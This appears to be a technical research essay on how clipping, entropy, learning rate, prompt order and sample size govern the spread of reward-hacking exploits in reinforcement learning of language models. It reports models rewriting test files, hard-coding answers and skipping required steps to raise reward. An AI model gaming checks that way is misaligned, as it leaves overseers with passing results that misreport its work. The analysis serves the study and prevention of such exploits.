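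The starting model also matters, which neither account explains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes training two checkpoints of one OLMo model on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. On one set of responses, the later checkpoint gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, adds a third explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. The review treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

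Shao et al. and Chen et al. disagree about whether clipping makes the model more accurate, but both find that under random rewards it moves probability toward what the model already tends to do. The shared finding matters more for violations, because whether this shift helps or hurts compliance depends on whether the model already tends to break the rule.

### Rare violations and common ones

None of these experiments measured violations, so any effect on violations is inferred. Suppose lower entropy means that the gaps between the three tokens' logits all grow by half, and higher entropy means that they all shrink by a third. Real training would not change the gaps so evenly, but the calculation gives a sense of the effect's size.

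The table covers two models. In the first, the violation has probability 0.001, as before. In the second, the distribution has the same shape, but the violation has probability 0.9 and an honest fix has 0.099.

| Entropy | Rare violation: expected edits in 8,192 responses | Common violation: groups of 16 with an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (gaps grow by half) | 0.3 | 44% |
| 0.33 (no change) | 8 | 81% |
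| 0.53 (gaps shrink by a third) | 71 | 96% |

Lower entropy makes the rare violation much harder to discover. At 0.3 expected edits per batch, about three batches in four would contain none. An upper clip at 1.2 would then help compliance by making discovery less likely and slowing growth afterward. Clip-Higher would weaken both effects.

The lower clip instead limits how fast a behavior's probability can fall. If a rare edit fails and training penalizes it, a clip at 0.8 lets its probability fall by at most 20% per batch, provided the ratio doesn't overshoot. Going from 0.001 to 0.0001 would take at least 11 batches. This could keep a failed exploit available until the model finds a version that works, as happened when Wu and Tang's models went back to rewriting their tests.

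Once a violation is common, lower entropy helps entrench it. The closest measured parallel is the Python habit, which grew from 65% to over 95% of responses even though the reward didn't favor it. Editing the tests could spread from a majority of responses to nearly all of them in the same way, even if it no longer passed more often than honest work.

But a reward that favors the behavior strengthens it far more than this bias does. When Shao and colleagues rewarded every response that contained the word "python", the habit appeared in more than 99% of responses within 20 steps, whereas random rewards strengthened it only gradually. In the running example, the violation raises the pass rate, so its entrenchment would probably come mostly from the reward and a little from the clip.

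Higher entropy keeps the model sampling some honest attempts, which matters most if the developer later corrects the reward so that edited tests score 0. A group in which all 16 responses edit the tests would then provide no gradient, so the model could learn to stop only from groups in which an honest attempt passes. Lower entropy makes those groups rarer. A tight upper clip could therefore delay a violation at first but make it harder to remove later.

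Entropy is a poor warning sign of either stage. For a simple choice between editing the tests and not editing them, entropy is 0.008 nats both when the model edits 0.1% of the time and when it edits 99.9% of the time. It rises to 0.69 nats in between, but a developer who tracks average entropy over thousands of tokens would be unlikely to notice a change at one token.

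## How often the ceiling stops the tokens that begin a violation

The ceiling can directly slow the growth of a violation only if it removes gradient from the tokens that begin one. If the edit token hits the ceiling in every batch, 35 batches is a fair estimate of how long a takeover takes. If it rarely does, something else determines how fast the violation grows, and raising the ceiling from 1.2 to 1.28 changes little. Several groups have recorded which tokens clipping affects, mostly while training models on mathematics.

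### Which tokens hit the upper clip

*DAPO* reports that during training of a 32-billion-parameter base model, the mean probability of tokens that passed the upper clip stayed below 0.2. The mean is low partly because a token that starts above 0.83 cannot rise by 20%. But tokens at 0.5 or 0.7 can hit the ceiling too, so a mean this low suggests that clipping falls mostly on less likely tokens. The mean doesn't show how many of them had probabilities as low as 0.001.

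In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B to give shorter answers and examined which tokens hit the upper clip. These were largely words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". They had much lower probabilities than unclipped tokens and appeared where entropy was higher, meaning the model had several plausible ways to continue. *CE-GPPO* (2025) also describes the tokens outside the clipping bounds as mostly improbable.

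The MiniMax team saw "However" and "Wait" pass the ceiling after one update in GRPO runs that started from a base model. *MiniMax-M1* reports that the problem was worse in the team's own architecture than in others. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) similarly report in *Klear-Reasoner* that, in preliminary experiments, the clip stopped high-entropy tokens at decision points after the first update. They add that Clip-Higher leaves the same problem for any token that passes the higher ceiling. Neither group gives counts, so these observations are weaker evidence than *DAPO*'s.

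Most of these findings describe the tokens that get clipped. They don't show that rare rewarded tokens usually get clipped, which must be true for the argument that clipping slows violations to hold. Every clipped token could be rare even if only one rare token in a hundred were clipped. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) comes closer to measuring how often clipping happens. Even with Clip-Higher, the upper clip often stopped high-entropy tokens, and it did so more often as entropy rose. Low-entropy tokens, mostly formatting and code, more often hit the lower clip.

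### Base models, aligned models and the higher ceiling

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares ceilings on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using both base models and aligned ones, which had already been through further training. In the base models, the clip affected only about 0.3% of tokens, and raising the ceiling barely changed entropy and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the aligned models, a higher ceiling slowed the loss of entropy and improved accuracy. Of the ceilings tested, 1.32 worked best for the smaller aligned model and 1.28 for the larger one.

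With the ceiling at 1.2, the clip most often stopped connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but". At 1.28, it stopped far fewer tokens, most often ordinary words and punctuation such as "is", "the" and the comma.

This seems to conflict with the finding that high-entropy tokens still hit the higher ceiling. Both can be true if "the" appears so often that it is the most frequently clipped token, even though the clip stops only a tiny share of its occurrences. The change in words gives some support to the view that Clip-Higher gives more room to tokens where behavior branches. It also suggests that the effect on a violation could depend on the starting model, and be smaller in a base model whose tokens rarely reach even the lower ceiling.

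### What a clip fraction can and can't show

The clip fraction is the share of tokens in a batch whose gradient the clip removes. It varies a great deal between methods.

| Model and method | What the clip applies to | Share of tokens clipped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 base models, PPO objective | Single tokens | About 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, before raising the ceiling | Single tokens | About 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSPO | Whole responses | Over 11% |
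| Qwen2.5-14B, GSPO | Whole responses | Over 15% |

The two GSPO figures are averages from *DCPO* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025). They are consistent with the roughly hundredfold gap between GSPO and GRPO that Zheng and colleagues measured on a larger model. That gap remained when Zheng's team adjusted the clipping ranges.

Clipping a higher fraction doesn't necessarily slow violations more, because the effect depends on what is clipped. If GSPO clipped 15% of responses regardless of what they contained, it would remove about 15% of the push toward test editing and toward everything else. Token-level clipping at 0.3% removes three tokens from a 1,000-token response. If one of them begins the edit, the update loses the part that most directly makes the violation more common.

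The fraction also depends on the scale of the ratio. *What Broke & Why* warns that GSPO clips almost nothing if a developer copies over the token-level bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, and almost everything if the developer forgets to adjust the ratio for length. After the first mistake, clipping is enabled but sets no ceiling in practice.

Token-level fractions are so low partly because most tokens can't reach the ceiling. Yang and colleagues found that after about 60 steps of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, around 95% of the tokens it generated had a probability above 0.9. After about 100 steps, it was 97%.

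Suppose the upper clip stops 0.5% of all tokens, and 5% of tokens are uncertain, meaning they have a probability of 0.9 or less. All the clipped tokens must come from that 5%, so the clip stops a tenth of the uncertain tokens. Only tokens in responses that beat their group's average can hit the upper clip. If those responses hold half the uncertain tokens, the clip stops a fifth of the uncertain tokens in them. The other four fifths would still grow more slowly than the ceiling allows, so the typical uncertain token would need more than the minimum number of batches even without the clip. A violation with a large and consistent advantage is more likely than the typical token to be clipped.

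The fraction also changes during training. Yang and colleagues saw it rise in all four of their models under DAPO, but under GRPO it rose in the two smaller models and fell in the two larger ones. The same ceiling could therefore affect a violation differently if the model finds it late in a run rather than at the start.

### What makes the clip act more often

In ordinary training, how often the clip stops a token depends mostly on the number of gradient steps per batch, but also on how the algorithm divides the batch. *DAPO* takes 16 steps on 512 responses each, so it uses each of the 8,192 responses exactly once. Each sampled token can therefore be used only once to raise its own probability. The clip prevents that increase only if earlier steps, on other responses, have already raised the token's probability past its ceiling.

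This makes a large difference for rare behavior. The word "Wait" may be unlikely at any given point, but it appears in many reasoning responses, so many earlier steps could raise its ratio. A test edit appears in only about eight responses per batch, and the first one is unlikely to lose its gradient because no other edit has yet raised its ratio.

Clipping also happens more often when samples are older. In asynchronous training, one program keeps writing responses while another updates the weights, so a response may come from a policy that is several updates old. Its ratios can then be far from 1 before it is first used. If the edit token's probability has been growing by 10% per update, the token's ratio in a response three updates old is 1.33, above both common ceilings. The lag makes the limit stricter per gradient step, because the token's probability can rise by only 20% over the whole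 lag before clipping applies.

Numerical differences between the sampling and training programs also make the clip act more often. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) measured this in asynchronous training of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Shorter responses earned a higher reward, so the best policy was to stop at once. The sampling program used 16-bit numbers. The training program used the same precision in one run and 32-bit numbers in another.

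| | Matched precision | Mismatched precision |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens clipped at step 3 | 1.0% | 13.5% |
| Average over the run | 8.5% | 15.5% |
| Learned the task within 100 steps | Yes | No |

At step 5 of the mismatched run, numerical error alone pushed the ratios of 17.2% of tokens outside the bounds, while actual changes in the policy did so for only 0.4%. Training recovered when the researchers either computed the ratio at matching precision or set ε so high that clipping never occurred. The second fix worked without removing the numerical error, which is good evidence that the false clipping, rather than the error itself, stopped the model from learning.

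The error was about 50 times larger for rare tokens than for common ones, but that figure probably overstates how much the error would slow rare violations. The rare tokens in that comparison had log-probabilities below −20, while the edit token's is −6.9, so its error would probably be smaller. False clipping also held back the one thing this model was supposed to learn, so a developer would see the reward stall and fix the mismatch. The MiniMax team did this when a similar problem stopped their reward from growing. They computed the output layer in 32-bit precision, which raised the correlation between the two programs' probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99.

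Zheng and colleagues describe a common way around the mismatch, which is to recompute the sampled tokens' old probabilities with the training program. They found another source of noisy ratios in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameter groups, called experts, for each token. In a 30-billion-parameter model, about 10% of the experts used for the same response were different after a single gradient step. Token ratios then fluctuated widely, so GRPO needed its stabilizing technique on this model. In such a model, a high clip fraction may reflect changes in which experts are active more than steady growth in any behavior.

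### One rare decision: opening the test file

None of these studies recorded how often the clip stops a token that begins a violation, so the only evidence is how closely such tokens resemble the ones that are clipped. The edit token has their main feature, a low probability. But clipped tokens such as "Wait" also tend to come at points where the model is undecided, and an edit to the tests can be a rare exception at a point where the model is nearly certain. In the earlier example with three possible next tokens, the agent opens the source file 90% of the time and the entropy is only 0.33 nats.

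The clip doesn't depend on entropy, so this difference doesn't exempt the edit token from clipping. How often edits occur probably matters more. Suppose a batch of 8,192 responses contains seven edits that pass, each in a different gradient step. Suppose also that each one raises the edit token's logit by the same amount on all the other prompts. If we ignore momentum and failed edits, a ceiling of 1.2 has the following effect.

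| Rise in logit per edit | Edits that keep their gradient | Ratio at the end of the batch | Ratio without a clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7 of 7 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.05 | 4 of 7 | 1.22 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | 2 of 7 | 1.22 | 2.01 |
| 0.3 | 1 of 7 | 1.35 | 8.17 |

The clip has no effect in the first row and a large effect in the last, so its effect depends on how far a single success spreads to other prompts. I expect that to vary with the learning rate and with how similar the prompts are, but the clipping studies don't measure it.

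If the violation starts at 0.0001 instead, a batch contains 0.8 edits on average, and about 80% of batches contain no second edit for the clip to stop. The ceiling therefore has almost no effect at the start, at any setting.

The ceiling matters more as the violation spreads. At a probability of 0.01, a batch contains about 74 passing edits. If each still added 0.02 to the logit, together they would multiply the token's probability by more than four without clipping. A ceiling of 1.2 would start removing their gradient after two or three steps. The ceiling is therefore more likely to slow growth from 5% to 50% of responses, when a developer could notice the edits, than growth from 0.1% to 1%.

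The overall clip fraction would not show this. With 1,000 tokens per response, the batch contains about 8 million tokens, so stopping five of the seven edits would add only 0.00006 percentage points to the clip fraction. To see whether the ceiling was slowing a violation, a developer would have to log the ratio at the tokens where the agent opens or changes a test file.

### Many likely steps

Some violations have no rare token. Suppose the developer tells the agent to check with the user at least once before it finishes. The agent has 50 chances to ask, and at each one the probability that it continues without asking is 0.87. The probability that it finishes without asking is 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.001, the same as for the test edit.

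Suppose also that responses without a question pass the tests more often, so training makes carrying on more likely at each point. The token for carrying on already has a probability of 0.87, so its ratio cannot reach the ceiling of 1.2 even if its probability rises to 1. If the probability rose to 0.95 at every point, the violation would appear in 7.7% of responses, about 80 times as many as before. At 0.986, it would appear in half. The token-level clip would allow either increase within one batch.

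The lower clip could still slow part of this. When a response asks a question and fails, training lowers the probability of the token that begins the question. That probability starts at 0.13, and the token loses its gradient below 0.104. If all the learning came from those failures, and no ratio overshot the bound, the violation could become only about four times as common per batch. But training on successful responses also raises the probability of the tokens for carrying on, and the clip doesn't limit that increase.

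Response-level clipping would limit this violation as much as it limits the test edit. GSPO's limit applies to the whole response, so fifty small increases count toward it just as one large increase does. If the response had 1,000 tokens and the rest of the wording stayed equally likely, the violation would again need at least 16 batches to reach half of all responses. GRPO's upper clip would not require more than one batch.

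How much this matters depends on which kind of violation is more common. Yang and colleagues' 95% figure shows that the upper clip cannot limit most of the tokens a trained model writes, but at most of those tokens the model has no real choice. Editing a forbidden file usually takes an identifiable decision, but a model may fail to ask, stop or report a problem without making one. A token-level ceiling offers very little protection for instructions of that second kind.

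## What set the speed in runs where exploits took over

Records of clipped tokens show where the ceiling can act, but they come from ordinary training where nobody counted exploits. The four views also differ on what sets the pace once an exploit is growing. It could be the ceiling or something else, such as the learning rate or the difficulty of the honest task. The obvious test is to train the same model several times with different clip ranges and count exploits at every step. No published study appears to have done this with a language model, either for exploits in general or for violations of an instruction.

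### The nearest experiments

The closest substitute is the work behind the image-generation remedy mentioned earlier. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, trained models that turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. For these models, the importance ratio compares the probabilities of continuous changes to the image, and its logarithm averages

−‖Δμ‖² / (2σ²Δt).

Here Δμ is how far training has shifted the model's predicted change, and σ²Δt is the variance of the noise at that step. The average is never positive, so the ratios tend to fall below 1 and rewarded samples rarely reach the upper clip. In these runs, the reward kept rising while a separate measure of image quality fell.

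The researchers then rescaled the ratios so that the upper clip worked again, and evened out the gradients between noisier and less noisy steps. The reward still rose quickly, but the separate measure stayed stable at a comparable reward. This is the best experimental evidence that a looser upper clip speeds up exploits, but it is indirect because the fix changed two things and the exploit didn't violate any instruction.

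Studies that vary the clip range have measured ordinary performance, with mixed results on speed. In *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026), an image model's training converged at about the same speed with ranges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that GRPO's progress on language models slowed drastically as the training samples got older and the clip removed more tokens. Widening the range helped, and a sweep of learning rates indicated that the wider range was not just acting like a higher learning rate. The two results are compatible if clipping limits speed only when it removes many updates.

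The ceiling may also affect a run's final result. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that raising the upper clip in DAPO's objective increases the final reward at first and then lowers it. In *OracleTSC* (2026), which trained a small language model to control traffic lights, larger upper clips lengthened travel times. The minimum batch counts don't include this possible effect, since they account only for the ceiling's limit on speed.

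### Planting a word and timing its spread

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post by Jessica Li, times the growth of a known exploit from a measured starting rate. Li chose a word and gave extra reward to every response that contained it, without telling the model. The reward was

(1 − w) × visible + w × hidden,

where "visible" is the score on the stated task, "hidden" is 1 if the word appears and 0 otherwise, and w sets the balance. The model was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, and each run had 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

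In one group of runs, the task was to write a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. The table compares Li's times with the minimum number of batches a single token would need at a ceiling of 1.2. The last column shows the chance that at least one of 128 stories contains the word at its starting rate.

| Word | Starting rate | Steps to 50% | One-token minimum | Chance that a batch contains it |
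|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 | 32 | 19% |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 28 | 33% |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 26 | 45% |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 20 | 87% |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | Over 99% |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when its run ended at step 100, so even the rarest word was close to taking over.

The two most common words took about the minimum time, and the three rarest took much longer. The last column suggests that the rare words were slower because many early batches contained nothing to reinforce, including most of those for "Tuesday". Li also attributes the delay for rare words to an early search phase.

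For words that started above about 1%, each doubling of the starting rate brought takeover three to five steps earlier. A probability that grows by 20% per step doubles in 3.8 steps, so the words grew about as fast as a clipping ceiling near 1.2 would allow. This is the best evidence in these runs that clipping slows a violation. But any steady growth of between 15% and 26% per step would produce the same pattern, whatever its cause.

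### Why this is a comparison and not a test

The post gives no clip range, so the ceiling on the ratio could have been higher than 1.2 or absent. Even a published range would not show that clipping limited the speed, because Wong and colleagues used on-policy training, where the clip has no effect.

Having many positions where a word can appear in a story doesn't by itself break the limit. If the word is rare at each of 300 positions and each probability rises by 20%, the share of stories containing it rises by at most 20%. But the ratio for a word is computed only where the model wrote it, and the rest of the story can also change. Rewarding "Tuesday" raised the share of stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, as the model moved toward adventure stories in which a named day fits better. If such stories became 20% more common per batch, and "Tuesday" became 20%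 more common within them, the word's overall rate would rise by 44%.

The starting rates are uncertain too. They match counts of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 in 640 stories. If that was the sample, the rate for "Tuesday" comes from a single story. "Midnight" could plausibly have started as high as 2.9%, which would lower the minimum number of steps it needed from 20 to 16. It took 18, so it is weak evidence that a word grew faster than a ceiling of 1.2 allows.

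### Competition from the stated task

In another group of runs, Li planted the word "silver" in a task with explicit requirements, such as writing exactly five sentences in lower case without commas. Li kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same and changed only how the requirements counted toward the visible score.

| Scoring of the stated task | Visible score in training | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
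|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the model could not improve its visible score, either because the task was too hard or because the score was already at its maximum. When the model could keep raising its score by doing the task honestly, the same word took up to twice as long to spread. That difference is far bigger than the effect of Clip-Higher, which shortens the one-token minimum by a quarter.

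These times suggest that the clipping limit alone did not set the speed. If "silver" had been growing as fast as clipping allowed in every run, changing the stated task would hardly have mattered. Something else limited its growth, at least in the slower runs, and raising the clipping limit would not have sped those runs up.

An exploit can also take over when it breaks a rule that counts toward the reward. Li added a requirement that no word contain the letter "v", which "silver" breaks. The word took over more readily with this requirement, because the visible score became harder to raise and the hidden reward was easier to increase.

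### When forbidding the topic sped things up

The runs closest to a real violation added the instruction "do not write about metals or metallic colors," which no check enforced. The 1-billion-parameter model reached 50% "silver" at step 41 with this instruction and at step 64 without it. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 50% at step 53 with it and at step 66 without it. With a prompt that allowed the model to optimize for any scoring pattern, the smaller model reached 50% at step 51, while the larger one did not reach it within 100 steps.

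Li suggests that naming metals makes related words more likely, even after "do not", which would give the exploit a higher starting rate. At 20% growth per step, though, a lead of 23 steps corresponds to a starting rate about 66 times as high, and a lead of 13 steps to one about 11 times as high. One sentence in a prompt seems unlikely to cause such a large increase by itself, so chance or weaker competition from the stated task may have contributed.

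Khalifa and colleagues found the opposite in *Countdown-Code*, where a ban on changing the tests cut exploits sharply. Their model was larger, at 7 billion parameters. Their prompt showed the full test file with or without the ban, so the ban introduced no new idea. By contrast, a ban on a topic can introduce it to a prompt that wouldn't otherwise mention it. An instruction can therefore lower or raise the starting probability of a violation, and the direction matters more than a small change in the ceiling.

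### 325 coding runs

For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In 305 of the runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but did not show it, so the model could write its own, easier version. In the other 20, the model could hard-code the answers to the visible examples. No instruction forbade either exploit, so neither was a violation.

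The paper defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses contain the exploit. Its settings table lists the optimizer, learning rate and KL penalty, but no clip range.

Onset varied widely between repeated runs of the same recipe. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others, they were off by 24% on average. Li's comparison of prompts seems to use only one run per prompt, so a gap like the one between 41 and 64 steps is weaker evidence than it looks.

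A higher starting rate did not always bring an earlier onset. In the hard-coding runs, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first, and deliberate hard-coding was much rarer. Hard-coding nevertheless came to dominate. If both had grown by the same 20% per batch, the more common one would have stayed ahead, so at least one was growing at some other rate. (Hard-coding could also have gained by depending on several unlikely tokens, each with its own ceiling.)

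### Learning rate and prompt order

Most of the runs used a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵. Deng and colleagues also trained the larger model ten times at 3 × 10⁻⁵, and apparently none of those runs reached onset, though the evidence is indirect. They record a run that never reaches onset as reaching it at the last step, and for these ten runs the error in predicting onset was exactly zero, both for their simulator and for the comparison between real runs. Errors of exactly zero would be very unlikely unless every run had ended without a takeover.

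Runs with this model and the run_tests() exploit averaged 193 steps. At a ceiling of 1.2, even an exploit that starts in one in a million responses needs only 72 batches to reach half of all responses once every batch reinforces it. So at the lower learning rate, the exploit almost certainly failed to take over because the steps were small, the model didn't discover it or honest solutions competed more strongly, not because of the ceiling. This supports the view that clipping sets no firm limit and that step size often matters more. It doesn't show whether the ceiling slowed the runs at the higher learning rate, where each step was more than twice as large.

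The order of the prompts also mattered. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of a correct response, an exploit and anything else on each prompt. They fitted it to real runs to estimate how the outcomes in one batch change those probabilities on every prompt. When fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset for eight recipes with the larger model with an average error of 11.3%.

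The simulator has no separate term for clipping, but clipping may still matter. If every run used the same clip range, the fitted coefficients would already include its effect.

Four prompt orders, chosen with the simulator's help, were meant to delay the exploit. In real training, these orders delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders of the same prompts. Doubling the one-token minimum through the clip alone would require lowering the ceiling from 1.2 to about 1.095, which would also hold back rare honest solutions. The reordered runs, by contrast, were slightly better at solving problems honestly before onset.

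Exploits began earlier when training started with the easiest problems than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones for later, when correct solutions are rare and compete only weakly with an exploit the model has already found. This explanation also fits Li's fastest run, in which the model could not do the stated task.

### The odds of finding a violation

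Deng and colleagues also varied the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 64 and found that sampling more responses can lead to earlier onset. This is partly because a larger sample is more likely to include a violation. If a violation has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n responses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Responses sampled | Violation probability 0.001 | Violation probability 0.0001 |
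|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 0.64% |
| 256 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 1,024 | 64% | 9.7% |

A typical training batch in these runs had 16 responses to each of 16 prompts, or 256 in total. At that size, a violation with a probability of 0.001 per response first appears after about four batches on average, and one with a probability of 0.0001 after about 40. With 64 responses per prompt, the averages fall to about two and ten batches.

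For the rarer violation, sampling four times as many responses shortens the wait by about 29 batches, while raising the clipping ceiling from 1.2 to 1.28 shortens the growth that follows by at most 12. For the more common violation, the larger sample saves about three batches and the higher ceiling saves up to nine.

Larger groups also give a rare success a stronger push. If exactly one of G responses passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 3.9 for 16 responses and 7.9 for 64. On a prompt where honest attempts always fail, the push on a violation with a small probability p, averaged over the group, is about p√(G − 1). Going from 16 responses to 64 roughly doubles it. The stronger push can bring the edit token to its ceiling sooner without raising the ceiling.

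The entropy view is also most useful for explaining discovery. Making a violation four times as likely improves the odds of finding it about as much as sampling four times as many responses. If more samples make exploits start earlier, a clip setting that raises entropy could plausibly do the same, even if the clip ceiling never limits the edit token. The 325 runs don't test this, because their records cover responses, rewards and exploits but not entropy.

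### How an exploit spreads through shared weights

Once a model has found an exploit on one prompt, its spread to others depends on how much the prompts have in common inside the model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, study this with a known formula for the effect of very small training steps:

d/dt log π(y | x) = (1/N) Σₓ′ Cov[r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′))].

The left side is how fast the log-probability of response y to prompt x changes. On the right, x′ runs over all N prompts, y′ is a response the model might give to x′, and r is the reward for y′. K measures how much a step that makes y′ more likely on x′ also makes y more likely on x. The covariance is positive when the responses with higher rewards tend to be the ones that make y more likely when reinforced.

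If each prompt had its own weights, K would be zero between different prompts, and the responses to a prompt could change only through training on that prompt. With shared weights, training on a prompt where a wrong answer is accepted tends to make that answer more likely on other prompts, and training on a prompt where it is rejected tends to make it less likely.

Li, Pandey and Chen tested this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters that multiplied two numbers from 2 to 9. There are only 64 such problems and 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They kept the number of accepted wrong answers fixed and varied how many problems shared the same one.

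Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted responses. The table gives the average change in that share, in percentage points.

| Training | Each problem accepts a different wrong answer | All problems accept the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, learning rate 0.001 | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Exact gradients, learning rate 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO | −10.3 | +66.3 |

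A wrong answer could take over if it was accepted on every problem, but it almost disappeared if it was accepted on only one. The GRPO runs used no importance ratio and no clipping, so clipping can't explain the difference between the columns. We also can't tell from these runs what clipping would have done.

The learning rate mattered as much as whether problems shared a wrong answer. At a learning rate of 0.001, the shared wrong answer ended at between 2% and 56% across ten runs, and its average rise was too small to distinguish from zero. At 0.003, it grew in all ten runs. At the two highest rates tested, even a wrong answer that was accepted for only one problem grew in every run, and accuracy collapsed.

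To check that shared weights were the cause, they trained a separate copy of the same transformer on each problem. The effect of a common wrong answer almost disappeared. When all problems accepted the same wrong answer, that answer's share fell by 9 points, and the copies kept 95.9% accuracy.

Editing the tests works on nearly every programming problem, so it resembles the common wrong answer. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest this may explain why the exploit in *Countdown-Code* grew so readily, but they have not measured it there. Their model is tiny and learned the wrong answers from examples before reinforcement learning, instead of discovering them.

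The result supports the view that clipping sets no firm limit on how fast an exploit grows, since much of the growth can come from prompts where the model has not sampled the exploit and there is no ratio to clip. But the analysis also implies that an exploit which works on only some prompts can grow early in training and shrink later, because the prompts where it fails push it down harder as the overall pass rate rises. If clipping delayed such an exploit long enough, it could change the outcome as well as the timing. An edit that passes on every prompt is not pushed down in this way, so a delay would not reverse its growth.

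### Exploits planted before reinforcement learning

The examples a model saw before reinforcement learning began made the largest difference in any of these experiments. In *Countdown-Code*, the few exploits among the worked solutions were enough to start a takeover. The teacher model had produced them, without being asked to, when it could not solve a puzzle. They stayed in the data because the researchers filtered the solutions only by whether the tests passed.

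Khalifa and colleagues then removed every exploit from the examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning on their most susceptible model. Its exploit rate stayed near zero for the whole run, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles without exploits. The clip range, whatever its value, was the same as in the run where exploits took over.

The one-token minimum does not predict a gap this large, because it rises by only 12 or 13 batches for each tenfold drop in the starting rate. Removing the examples seems to have made the exploit so rare that the model seldom or never sampled it, so there was no growth for the ceiling to limit.

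The examples also influenced which exploit took over. In nearly every exploit, the fine-tuned model rewrote the function that checks the answer. A smaller model that found its exploit through reinforcement learning alone left the tests alone and changed the target number to one it could reach.

### Speed and direction

An exploit does not always gain on honest work, even if the reward treats them the same. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it does, again for very small training steps without clipping. In their simplest case, a model has three possible responses to one prompt: a correct one, an exploit and one that the checker rejects. The log-odds of the exploit against the correct response then change at the rate

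(1 − p)(p_H − p_G),

where p_H is the probability of the exploit, p_G that of the correct response, and p their sum. The exploit gains only if it is already more common than the correct response. On its own, a rare exploit would lose.

In a model that shares weights between responses, an exploit's share of accepted responses grows if the sum of two terms is positive. The first is proportional to that share, so it is close to zero while the exploit is rare and gets stronger as the exploit spreads. The second, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive when the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones favor exploits even more. For example, learning to aim for passing tests could cause leakage in a coding agent if it makes editing the tests more likely by a larger factor than it does fixing the code. A rare exploit needs positive leakage to start spreading. A ceiling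 limits how far the exploit's probability can move in a batch, but doesn't determine whether leakage is positive.

They also trained a half-billion-parameter language model to replace digits according to a set of rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the rest were wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture with 30% correct responses and 30% exploits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. A behavior that starts at 30% can reach 97% in seven batches under a ceiling of 1.2, so clipping could have done little to prevent the exploit from taking over.

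Moya and colleagues prove that a correction based only on the training record cannot guarantee fewer exploits without also risking correct responses. They apply the result to the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Clipping uses only token probabilities and advantages, so the same reasoning should apply to it. If clipping favors honest solutions over exploits in a run, the reason has to be the circumstances of that run, such as an honest pass rate that is already rising.

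Better information about correctness can change the direction of training. When Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the updates, the same model reached 95.2% correct.

A more accurate reward has a similar effect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two models as graders of medical answers, with the same GRPO settings. With the weaker grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with the stronger grader it stayed between 15% and 21%.
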